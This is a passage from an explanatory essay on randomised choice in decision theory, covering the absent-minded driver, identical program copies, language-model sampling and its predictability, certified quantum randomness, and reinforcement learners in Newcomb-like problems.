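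He has no reason to depart from the plan, and this is true only when q is 2/3. The reasoning resembles Harper's defence of the even mixture in Damascus and has the same weakness, since turning off looks just as good as tossing the coin. It also works only if he can toss a coin. If he can only use pure plans and has decided to drive on, turning off looks better even when he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed.

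The calculation depends on the 0.6, which comes from counting visits to exits. The driver might instead count journeys, and divide the probability of each journey equally among the exits he meets on it. A third of his journeys end at the first exit and the rest pass it on the way to the second, so the first exit gets a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Driving on now looks worth 5/3 and turning off 4/3, so the plan is no longer stable. Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which count is right, but they show that counting journeys can lead to bad bets. Suppose chance sends a driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, with equal probability, and he always drives on. If he counts journeys, he thinks at each exit that he has an even chance of being on the shorter road, so he accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if he is and loses $1 otherwise. He wins $1.10 on the shorter road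 but loses $2 on the longer one, because he takes the bet at both exits.

That bet only traps a driver who ignores that he will also accept it at the other exit. An EDT driver would count both losses and decline. EDT can also preserve the original plan. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern observed that if the driver counts journeys, any plan has the same value at an exit as it had in the bar, so a driver who lets his beliefs vary with the plan he is considering will still choose 2/3.

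Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accept that Aumann and colleagues' assumption is plausible but deny that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why the driver should think that a change of mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is much the same disagreement as that between CDT and EDT. They also doubt that a theory of rational choice may assume that the driver has a coin, and they think the paradox is strongest when he has none. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* adds variants with less orderly information in which the best plan is not the best action when the time comes.

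An updateless agent avoids the argument, because reaching an exit doesn't make it reconsider. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that such an agent gets 2/3 by the same calculation as the man in the bar. An agent that instead updated on visits and then chose for both exits would prefer the inferior 5/9 plan. This doesn't affect the comparison made in the bar, where everyone agrees that the randomised plan is better than both pure ones.

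### Two copies of one program

Isbell saw problems like the driver's as those of an organisation whose members act at different moments under one set of instructions. Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), likewise treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to reach the first exit and neither in control of the other. If one always turned off and the other always drove on, the average payoff would be 2. The driver can't achieve this because each agent would have to know which of the two it was.

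Identical computer programs can face the same difficulty. Suppose that somebody runs two copies of a program, and each must pick task A or task B without communicating. They earn 1 if they pick different tasks and nothing if they pick the same one. Deterministic copies with the same inputs always pick the same task, so they always fail. If each copy instead picks A with probability p, using its own coin, the chance that they differ is

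2p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2, where they succeed half the time. Copies that draw pseudo-random numbers from the same seed fail every time.

The averaging result fails here for the same reason as with predictors. Each copy's payoff depends on what the other does, and the probability of each of the other's choices varies with how the copy itself chooses. The problem is therefore Newcomb-like even though nobody predicts anything, and the theories differ on it as they did on the merchant's coin in Damascus. A CDT copy will never pay for a coin, because at least one task always looks worth 1/2 or more. If both copies start with the same beliefs and settle on the same task, they earn nothing. EDT and the policy-level theories assign 0 to each pure act and 1/2 to the coin, so an agent following one of them would pay any fee below 1/2 for the coin. A CDT agent that chooses only ratifiable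 acts will also toss a coin, but only if it is free.

A serial number would be more useful than a coin. If one copy is number 1 and the other is number 2, the rule that odd numbers take A and even numbers take B always makes them choose differently. Zollman describes a similar case in poker, where Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed that a player can use his own cards to decide when to bluff, instead of tossing a coin. Any private difference between the copies would work, and a coin helps only because it creates one. If the copies toss coins and may try again after each failure, the chance that they still haven't chosen differently after ten rounds is about 0.1%.

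Zollman also discusses the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe that is pleasant only when it isn't too crowded. In many equilibria, certain people go and the others stay at home. In the only equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule, they all randomise. That rule might appeal to someone setting policy for the whole town, because it is simple and treats everybody alike. But once the others follow it, no individual has a reason to prefer it to going or staying at home. Similarly, if one of the two copies tosses a fair coin, the other succeeds half the time whatever it does, so only someone choosing the rule for both has a reason to prefer randomising.

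### When randomising is strictly better

Zollman asks when a rational agent should strictly prefer randomising to every alternative, and he finds few clear cases. His main worry is that an agent who preferred the coin toss to each of the acts it might select will be disappointed by any result and want to toss again.

One of his examples is a traveller choosing between two flight itineraries. The short one is better unless the first flight is late, and she knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. Like the cautious buyer of boxes, she judges each option by its lowest expected value. Suppose the short trip is worth 1 if the first flight is on time and 0 if it is late, while the long trip is worth 0.2 and 0.8 in those cases. The lowest expected values are then 0.30 for the short trip, 0.32 for the long one and 0.46 for letting a fair coin decide, because a higher chance of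 delay makes the short trip worse but the long one better. She therefore prefers the coin. If it selects the short trip, however, her lowest expected value falls to 0.30, and she will wish she had booked the long one. This case drops the assumption that the agent has a single probability for each state.

A father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert may toss a coin to be fair. The averaging result doesn't cover this case, because he values equal chances as well as outcomes, but the chances are no longer equal once the coin has landed. A scientist may assign patients to treatments at random because a suspicious colleague would reject any other method. Randomising then affects the colleague as well as selecting the groups, and the scientist would do just as well if she chose the groups herself and convinced him that they were random. Zollman finds the same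 in many games, where the agent wants to be unpredictable to an opponent but gains nothing from being uncertain about its own act.

Zollman thinks the absent-minded driver is perhaps the strongest argument for randomising, but he suspects that it too leads to regret. In his version, getting home is worth 3, so the best plan is to turn off with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/8. On reaching a turning, the driver thinks there is a 3/7 chance that it is the right one, so turning off for certain is worth 9/7. Zollman says this is more than the plan is worth, but 9/8 was the plan's value before the journey began. Given the driver's beliefs at the turning, keeping to the plan is also worth 9/7.

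The driver may still want to revise the odds for both turnings together, but has no reason to regret the result of a single toss, because turning off and driving on are equally good at each turning. Neither copy has reason for regret either, since a copy whose coin has selected A still has an even chance that the other will pick B. Zollman's general worry therefore counts against the traveller's coin and the father's, but much less against the cases where randomising lets several separate choices differ.

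### Randomness in place of memory

Icard argues that any real agent, like the forgetful driver, has a limited memory and can gain from randomising because of it. He offers two justifications for acting at random. The simpler one applies when an agent has run out of time to think and the best option it has found so far involves chance. A footballer who can't work out where the goalkeeper will dive might reasonably settle for an even chance of shooting left or right. Randomising may be only a stopgap in such cases. The physicist E. T. Jaynes believed that for every randomised method there is a better one without randomness that takes more thought.

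Icard's other justification holds even if thinking takes no effort. Suppose a machine watches a long series of tosses of one coin and must keep guessing which of two equally likely coins it is. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 90%. The machine can store only its current guess. The best deterministic machine guesses the 99% coin until it sees tails, then guesses the 90% coin from then on. After 100 tosses it is right about 68% of the time. Because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails, the figure drops to 57% after 200 tosses and is close to 50% after 500.

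A better machine also switches to the 90% coin when it sees tails, but then has about a 3% chance of switching back each time it sees heads. It is right about 77% of the time, however long the series. Switching back after a run of heads would be sensible, but the machine has no memory to count a run. A small chance of switching after each heads has a similar effect, because a long run gives it many opportunities to switch.

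With unlimited memory, an agent could replace any randomising program with a lottery over deterministic programs, drawn at the start. By the averaging result, the best program in the lottery would do at least as well as the lottery. The replacement fails here because every deterministic machine that stores only its current guess ends up close to 50%, so no lottery over such machines can reach 77%. The randomising machine that reaches 77% is absent-minded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, since it returns to the same guess many times and keeps no record of how often it has been there.

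Icard returns to the stop sign, and now has the driver meet 35 of them. The risk and cost of a ticket at each are as before, but the wear from stopping K times is now 1.1 multiplied by itself K times, so each stop does more damage than the last. The expected costs are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 70.0 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
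| Stop at exactly 32 signs | 27.1 |

The last policy is best, but it requires the driver to keep count. A driver who can't remember earlier signs does best by randomising, and does only slightly worse than one who can count. If each stop were equally bad, the signs would be separate problems and randomising would not help.

Another of Icard's examples supports his argument less well. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different customers came in during a year, without keeping a list. She can randomly pick a formula that assigns each customer a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. Repeat visits don't change it, and dividing 1 by it gives an estimate. No deterministic method with so little memory is approximately right for every possible sequence of customers. But the owner picks her formula only once, so she is choosing at random among deterministic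 methods. If she had probabilities for the possible sequences, at least one fixed formula would do as well on average. Randomising protects her against the worst sequence, but that protection is valuable only if she cares about more than the average or can't say how likely each sequence is.

Shortage of computing time is a weaker reason to randomise than shortage of memory. Computer scientists once hoped to find problems that only a randomising program could solve in a reasonable time, but Icard reports that most now believe there are none of the standard kind. He notes that most also expect randomness to bring no such advantage when a program's memory can grow slowly with the size of the problem. His own result concerns agents whose memory has a fixed limit, however much information they receive.

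Animals sometimes behave as this argument would suggest. In an experiment that Icard describes, Machado (1993) rewarded pigeons for pressing a left and a right key in varied orders. When the birds had to press the two keys equally often, they learned to alternate, and when they had to balance all sequences of two, many learned to press each key twice before switching. Balancing all sequences of three requires a repeating pattern of eight presses, which no bird learned. Nearly all ended up pressing in an order statistically indistinguishable from chance, which balances the sequences almost as well over a long session. Icard accepts that the pattern is hard to discover as well as to remember, so both of his justifications may apply to the pigeons.

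## Where a machine's randomness comes from and who can predict it

The cases so far have given the agent a coin whose outcome the predictor either can or cannot foresee. For a computer program, whether the predictor can foresee the outcome depends on how the program gets its random numbers. Most current AI agents are built on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally use random numbers to pick each token.

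The network first reads the text so far and computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary. The program then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how strongly the program favours high-scoring tokens. Finally, a pseudo-random generator started from a seed supplies a number between 0 and 1 that decides the token. If, at a temperature of 1, the next token will be "heads" with probability 0.7 or "tails" with probability 0.3, the program writes "heads" when the number is below 0.7 and "tails" otherwise. Halving the temperature raises the chance of heads to 0.84, and doubling it lowers the chance to 0.60. At a temperature of zero the program always writes "heads". After choosing a token, the program adds it to the text and starts again.

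None of this is physically random. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) expresses a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and the seed. Someone who has all three and the weights (the numbers that define the network) can repeat the computation and get the same text, so to them the model's choice is a pure act. Someone who has everything except the seed can work out the 0.7 and the 0.3 but not which token will come up, like Harper's version of Death, who foresees the odds but not the outcome. Someone without the weights can still estimate the odds by asking the model the same question many times. With 100 replies, the standard error for an even mixture is 5 percentage points.

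Many language models now write a long passage of reasoning before they answer, and chance affects every token of it. No single step shows the odds of the final answer, so even a predictor with the weights has to estimate them from many complete runs. The physicist Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, remarks that predicting a program is no mystery, because one only has to run another copy with the same inputs. For a language model those inputs include the seed, so a predictor that has both the weights and the seed needs only one run.

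### Whether a second run gives the same text

At a temperature of zero, the seed shouldn't matter, and the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this on Qwen3-235B. The lab asked the model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

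The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how it splits up the sums. A common explanation had been that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one comes first, and the texts diverge from there.

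The lab then rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were now identical, but a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the fix into SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, as well as batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips affect the output, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of thought.

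A predictor with the weights, the prompt and the seed might therefore still forecast wrongly because it doesn't know how busy the server will be. But server load would be a poor source of randomness, because nobody chooses the odds and it changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. Even at the point where the Feynman replies first diverged, a predictor who always named the more common continuation would have been right 99.2% of the time. Whoever runs the server can also record the batch sizes or install the fix, and has good reason to, since exact reproducibility helps with testing and training.

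### Asking a language model to toss a coin

The random number generator picks tokens in proportion to the probabilities the network computes, which may differ from the probabilities someone asked for. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to answer 0 or 1 with a stated probability, and collected 100 answers for each of 101 probabilities between 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 70B's frequencies were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Correct sampling would be off by about 3 points by chance. Stating the probabilities of both answers in the prompt reduced Llama's error to about 12 points, but the best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Llama was much better at judging whether a list of results fitted a given probability than at producing one.

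*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 harder problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or shuffling a list. A model passed a problem if a statistical test couldn't distinguish its 100 answers from the correct distribution. An ordinary pseudo-random generator passed every time. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed on 33% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%. A small Llama model's answers closely matched the probabilities inside its network, so the fault lay in those probabilities and not in the generator that sampled from them.

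Raising the temperature can help, but it pushes all the options towards equal odds, which is wrong for a 90–10 mixture. Reasoning can make matters worse. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six recent models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the more likely letter every time. GPT-6 Luna picked the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been correct. A predictor can forecast such a model without the seed by naming the more likely option.

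When the models could see their earlier choices, they balanced their answers too evenly. Foster had each model choose between two letters ten times in a row at even odds. All 48 sequences from Gemma 4 contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do this in about 12 of 48. The overall frequencies were correct, but anyone who had seen the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth.

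### Random strings and random-number tools

Misaki and Akiba found a way to get better mixtures by changing only the prompt. They told the model to write a random string first and then to calculate its choice from the string. With two options, for instance, the model can add up the numerical codes of the characters and choose according to whether the total is odd or even. This works even if the characters are biased. If each code has a 60% chance of being odd, independently of the others, then after n characters the total differs from even odds by

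½ × (0.2)ⁿ

After five characters the difference is less than 0.02 percentage points. The characters in a string written by a language model won't be fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba use a more elaborate calculation to prove a similar result for correlated characters.

The method was tested on five models. For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the score measured the distance between the requested and actual frequencies, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The method reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 69.6 to 1.5, while an ordinary pseudo-random generator scored 1.9. A model also played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs that look for patterns in an opponent's earlier moves. It roughly broke even when it used random strings, did worse when simply told to play at random, and lost consistently when it could play as it liked.

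Those programs could use only the earlier moves. A predictor with the weights, the prompt and the seed could reproduce both the string and the choice, so the method offers no protection against it. Misaki and Akiba found that a model could write complicated strings at a temperature of zero, where it uses no random numbers. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its own prompting method is not a cryptographically secure generator. A generator is cryptographically secure if nobody without the seed can feasibly work out its next number from the earlier ones, which correct frequencies don't guarantee.

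The alternative is to bring in random numbers from outside. Xiao and colleagues used a program to toss a fair coin and asked the model to accept or reject each result. To get a 30% chance of a 1, the model should accept every 0 but only three-sevenths of the 1s. The method reduced Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6. When the program always proposed a 1 instead of tossing a coin, the error rose to about 12 points, so the coin accounted for much of the improvement.

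Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and with it they could follow stated probabilities about as well as a true random process would. He also had them play a game in which one player wins more by matching the opponent's choice and the other by differing. In equilibrium, each player chooses with odds that make the opponent's two options equally good. If the first player's prize for matching on one option goes up, that player should therefore still choose each option half the time. Without the tool, the models chose the option with the raised prize in at least 95% of replies when the prize was highest. In an earlier experiment, 96% of the people did the same.

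| Model | Average error without tool (points) | Average error with tool (points) | How often it used the tool in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | Nearly always |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% |

The errors come from the task with stated probabilities. The last column covers games with a raised prize (for Gemini, only games with the highest prize).

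With the tool available, an opponent who had studied the last four models could still earn 4–14% more than its equilibrium payoff. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna. In many of the replies he read from games without the tool, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly but then settled on one option. Gemma 4 wrote in one reply that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". As with Harper's even mixture in Damascus, the equilibrium gave the model no reason to prefer tossing a coin to simply picking an option, so a designer who wants an agent to randomise may have to require it.

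### Physical sources and certificates

A random-number tool may itself be pseudo-random, in which case anyone who knows its algorithm and seed can predict its output. Many processors therefore include a hardware generator, a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. Operating systems often use these bits to seed a cryptographically secure generator. A predictor would then have to measure the noise, read the computer's memory or tamper with the equipment. The user still has to trust the manufacturer, because a chip that replayed a stored list of random-looking bits could pass the same statistical tests as a working hardware generator.

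Quantum physics offers a way to check a device without trusting its maker, based on a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964. Cavalcanti explains it with two sets of boxes, one in Amsterdam and one in Brisbane. Each box has a red button and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour, marked +1 or −1, and destroys the other marble. Write a for the number on a marble in Amsterdam and b for the number on its counterpart in Brisbane, with r and g for the colours. Over many pairs of boxes, the players work out the average of each product in

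F = a_r b_r + a_r b_g + a_g b_r − a_g b_g

Suppose that every number was already on its marble, and that the boxes had no information about which buttons people would press. For each pair,

F = a_r(b_r + b_g) + a_g(b_r − b_g)

One of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F is 2 or −2 and its average can't be above 2. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles can bring the average up to 2√2, about 2.83. If the boxes can't signal to each other, an average above 2 shows that the numbers were not all fixed beforehand, so the results contain some real unpredictability.

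In the *Nature* paper *Traceable random numbers from a non-local quantum advantage*, Kavuri and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test to set up a public randomness beacon. The beacon is a collaboration between the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder. In its first 40 days, it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, publishing 512 random bits each time it succeeded. Several organisations keep linked records of the process, so anyone can check afterwards that nobody altered it. The certificate depends on the assumptions that the two measuring stations could not communicate during a measurement and that the devices could not predict which measurement would come next.

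The bits are unpredictable only until the beacon publishes them. That would be enough in Newcomb's problem if the agent announced that it would follow a future set of bits and the predictor had to fill the boxes before they were published. Everyone could later check whether the agent had followed them. The announcement would not help against a predictor who punishes randomising.

In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (*Nature*, 2025), Liu and colleagues sent randomly generated problems over the internet to a quantum computer with 56 quantum bits, which had to answer far faster than an ordinary computer could have faked the answers. They used supercomputers to check a sample of the answers and certified 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability on which a fair coin toss counts as one bit. The user doesn't have to trust the quantum computer's operator,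 but the certificate only rules out cheating by someone with limited computing power, and it rests on unproven assumptions about how hard the problems are. The operator also sees the bits as the machine produces them, so they couldn't hide a choice from an operator who could still rearrange the outcomes.

### A quantum game against causal decision theory

Cavalcanti uses the same boxes to argue against CDT. Alice, in Amsterdam, chooses which buttons to press, while a friend in Brisbane presses buttons at random. She wins $1,000,000 if F exceeds 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can instead take $1,000 and not play. She has seen many people play, and nearly all of them won. The host tells her that the boxes predicted which buttons people would press and that their makers numbered the marbles accordingly, which is how F can exceed 2.

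If Alice believes this and follows CDT, she treats the numbers on the marbles as fixed and ignores their correlation with her choice of buttons. She then expects F to be at most 2, so she declines. As in Newcomb's problem, the people who don't follow CDT get the million. But physicists could actually stage this game, with entangled particles in place of the boxes.

Alice might know some physics and reject the host's explanation. Physicists disagree about what, if anything, causes quantum correlations, and Cavalcanti considers four accounts.

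| Account of the correlations | Highest average F that CDT should expect |
|---|---|
| They have no cause | 2, in Cavalcanti's view |
| Distant events can influence each other directly | 2.83 |
| Hidden facts about the particles are correlated with people's choices of measurement (superdeterminism) | 2 |
| Choices influence the past | 2.83 |

Let ε be Alice's total probability for the accounts on which CDT should expect no more than 2. Her causal expectation of F is then at most

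2ε + 2√2(1 − ε)

This is below 2.83 whenever ε is above zero. Cavalcanti concludes that, however small ε is, the host can set the winning score between Alice's expectation and the true value, so that she again bets against quantum mechanics. More evidence can't help her, because all four accounts predict the same results.

This last step doesn't work for the game as he describes it. Alice's prize depends on whether F exceeds the winning score, not on the average value she expects F to take. If ε is 1%, then by CDT's standard she has a 99% chance of being in a world where F comes out near 2.83, so playing is worth about $990,000. She would take the $1,000 instead of playing only if ε were above 99.9%.

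The host can repair the argument by changing the safe payment instead of the winning score. If he offers Alice $995,000 not to play, she accepts, although she is almost certain that she would have won the million. He can make such an offer for any ε above zero, but it can't cost her more than a fraction ε of the prize. An agent that gives superdeterminism a probability of one in a billion would lose at most a tenth of a cent.

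Cavalcanti considers the objection that people may ignore extremely unlikely hypotheses, such as that drinking a cup of tea will destroy the universe. He replies that this hypothesis is cancelled out by an equally unlikely one, that *not* drinking the tea will destroy it. Superdeterminism has no such counterpart, and it has at least one attraction, since it doesn't require influences that travel faster than light or backwards in time. He admits that it has very little credibility among physicists, because it needs correlations that look conspiratorial. The argument therefore works mainly against agents who think quantum correlations have no cause and who accept his view of what CDT then recommends. Causal theorists could dispute that view, or say, as Lewis did of Newcomb's problem, that the game rewards irrationality. Cavalcanti points out that their bets would then reveal their opinions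 about the causes of quantum correlations, which no experiment can test.

The game also avoids the tickle defence, a common defence of EDT. According to that defence, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already knows whatever the predictor based the forecast on, so its act provides no further evidence and EDT agrees with CDT. Alice can't learn the corresponding facts about the boxes. Cavalcanti argues that anyone who learned the hidden facts about the particles could use them to send signals faster than light.

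If superdeterminism were true, a score above 2 would not certify that the beacon's results were unsettled beforehand, because the devices' hidden states could be correlated with the choice of measurements. But if nobody could learn those hidden states, no predictor could use them, and a quantum coin would still protect the man in Damascus even though its result was completely determined in advance.

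## AI agents that learn from, or are simulated by, others

The agents discussed so far knew how the predictor would respond to them. An AI system often has to learn this by trial and error, which usually involves acting at random. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly picks an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices. Many such programs estimate what each action is worth and usually take the one with the highest estimate. If they always did so, one unlucky result could lower the estimate for a good action so far that they never took it again, so they also explore, sometimes taking an action just to find out what it does.

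An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks another at random. A softmax agent turns its estimates into probabilities with the same formula that language models use to pick tokens, so it often tries actions that look nearly as good as the best one. Designers usually lower ε or the softmax temperature over time so that the agent explores less as it learns more.

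Exploration works for the same reason as a randomised medical trial. Chance decides which action the agent takes, so over many attempts nothing else can explain why one action earns more than another. But exploration compares the actions under one set of conditions, and those conditions may depend on how the agent generally behaves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues illustrated this with a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Journeys take longer on careful days, but the drop in accidents more than makes up for this, so careful driving looks better.

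Now suppose that these cars are everywhere and people know that they rarely take risks. Other drivers cut in front of them and don't give way, so journeys take much longer than they did on the careful days of the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial's result was correct for one careful day, but it couldn't include the effect of a reputation for being careful. Bell and colleagues cite real reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars.

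### Learning to take both boxes

Bell and colleagues model such cases by letting the reward depend on the agent's policy (its odds of taking each action) as well as on the action it takes. Their version of Newcomb's problem has 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's current chance of one-boxing. This is the proportional rule again. The two actions have expected rewards of

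one-box: 10p

two-box: 10p + 5

and the policy as a whole is worth

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Whatever the agent's probability p of one-boxing, its trials show that two-boxing earns 5 more, so it lowers p. But each reduction lowers its average reward. It ends up always two-boxing, which earns 5, when always one-boxing would earn 10. This can happen even if its estimates are accurate.

Bell and colleagues consider an agent that comes to favour the actions with the highest estimates, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. They prove that any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. If some other action were better given that policy, exploration would reveal this and the agent would move towards it. Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a standard for rational people, but an agent that settles on a policy meets this standard without being programmed to. Someone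 who builds an ordinary learning agent may therefore have chosen something close to CDT without meaning to.

An agent that stops exploring too early has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Always one-boxing meets this condition because it involves only one action. An agent could therefore keep one-boxing if it abandoned two-boxing before learning that two-boxing pays more, but a designer could hardly rely on this.

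The outcome also depends on whether the predictor can foresee the agent's random numbers. In the version above, the predictor knows p but can't foresee individual choices. Bell and colleagues consider this realistic for AI, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while its odds can be read from its code. But a predictor that also had the seed could foresee every exploratory choice. The box would then be full whenever the agent tried one-boxing and empty whenever it tried two-boxing, giving rewards of 10 and 5 respectively. The same learning rule would then lead the agent to one-box, and in this example it would earn twice what it earns when its random choices are unpredictable.

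### Agents that never settle down

A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change continuously with the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. Bell and colleagues expect such continuity to be common, because a predictor that can't read the exact probabilities from the agent's code can still estimate them by sampling. The seller who empties the boxes for anyone who randomises violates this condition, since her response changes abruptly when the probabilities move away from 0 or 1.

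Even when a ratifiable policy exists, the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the even mixture is both ratifiable and best, but an ε-greedy agent can't adopt it because it always favours one city. Death goes there, the agent's estimate for that city falls, and it switches to favouring the other. An agent that explores 1% of the time survives about 2% of the time. Over the years it may well spend half its nights in each city, but this doesn't help if Death always knows which one it currently favours.

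A softmax agent can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of Death in Damascus where going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there. If p is the agent's chance of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 10 − 5p and Damascus 10p. These are equal at p = 2/3, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 6.67. An agent that always went to Aleppo would get only 5. The softmax agent chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3 when its estimate for Aleppo exceeds its estimate for Damascus by 0.69 times the temperature, so the gap has to shrink as the temperature falls. The agent reliably found the right mixture when the temperature fell slowly enough.

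Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions evenly. But an agent that is close to mixing evenly learns to mix less evenly. They prove that a softmax agent facing this problem will almost surely never settle on a policy.

Bell and colleagues suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the same odds as the agent. The best policy is to always play one move, because the opponent then does too and every round is a draw. But if the agent always plays rock, paper would win, so it switches to paper, which makes scissors look better, and so on. Playing the three moves with equal probability would remove the incentive to switch, but it scores −3 per round on average. In experiments, ε-greedy agents kept cycling through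 the three moves, staying longer with each one as time went on. They have not proved that this continues indefinitely.

All these agents learn the value of actions. A program can instead learn the value of whole policies, as a car company would if it had its cars drive carefully for a year, then aggressively for a year. Bell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which learners of this kind come to choose the policy that EDT would favour, but each trial must last long enough for other people to notice the change. Their paper doesn't analyse methods that directly adjust an agent's odds of choosing each action, which developers commonly use to train language models. In their standard form, these methods also ignore how those odds affect the predictor, so they would push the agent towards two-boxing in the Newcomb example.

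### Acts that an agent is certain not to perform

Random action can also help an agent that already knows the rules and only has to reason about them. EDT needs the probability of each state given each act, which is

P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it won't do a, this conditional probability is 0 divided by 0, which could be anything. A person is rarely that certain, but a program might read its own code and work out what it will do. If it concludes that it will take both boxes, its beliefs leave open what would happen if it took one. It could assume that the opaque box would be empty and never find out otherwise, because it never takes just one. An agent that relies on logical proof has a similar problem. In ordinary logic, "if I take one box, I will get nothing" is true of any agent that doesn't take one box. CDT is less affected, because it uses the probabilities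 of the states and a causal model of what each act would do in them.

If the agent acts at random with some small probability, every act has a positive probability and the formula gives an answer. But for an act the agent rarely performs, the answer describes what happens when an agent that usually does something else performs it. For example, with the standard prizes and the proportional rule, if the agent two-boxes 99% of the time, the opaque box is full 1% of the time, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Both figures are right, but the agent can't tell from them that always one-boxing would bring $1,000,000.

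Exploring can also be harmful. Against a predictor that requires a 99.95% chance of one-boxing, a one-boxer that explores 1% of the time loses the million. A random act by a car at a junction, or by a program with access to a bank account, might do more harm than the information is worth.

The agent could instead imagine taking each act with a small probability and work out what the value approaches as that probability shrinks to zero. It would then never have to act at random, but it would have to decide what the imaginary randomness is connected to, in particular whether the predictor would have foreseen the result.

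### When CDT and EDT agree

If an agent knows its own odds and every act has at least a small chance, there is an argument that CDT and EDT rate its acts identically. Call the odds d. Suppose that the act depends on nothing except d and a chance device that is unrelated to anything else. Once the agent knows d, finding out which act the device has picked tells it nothing more about what the predictor did:

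P(s | a, d) = P(s | d)

EDT uses the left-hand side to value an act and CDT uses the right-hand side, so they assign each act the same value. If each theory lets the agent give substantial probability only to the acts the theory rates highest, the same mixtures are stable under both. Both then recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, apart from the small chance of exploring, and mixing evenly in Damascus. This is a form of the tickle defence in which the act is uninformative because the agent already knows its odds of choosing it.

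The argument assumes that only the chosen mixture influences the act, so it fails when a pseudo-random seed also influences it. Suppose the agent knows it will two-box with probability 0.99, and the predictor has the seed. If the generator selects one-boxing, the predictor has foreseen this and filled the box. The act is then evidence about the box even for an agent that knows its exact odds, so EDT favours one-boxing and CDT favours two-boxing, as in the original problem. Plommer's version of Death also violates the assumption, because Death foresees the result of the agent's coin.

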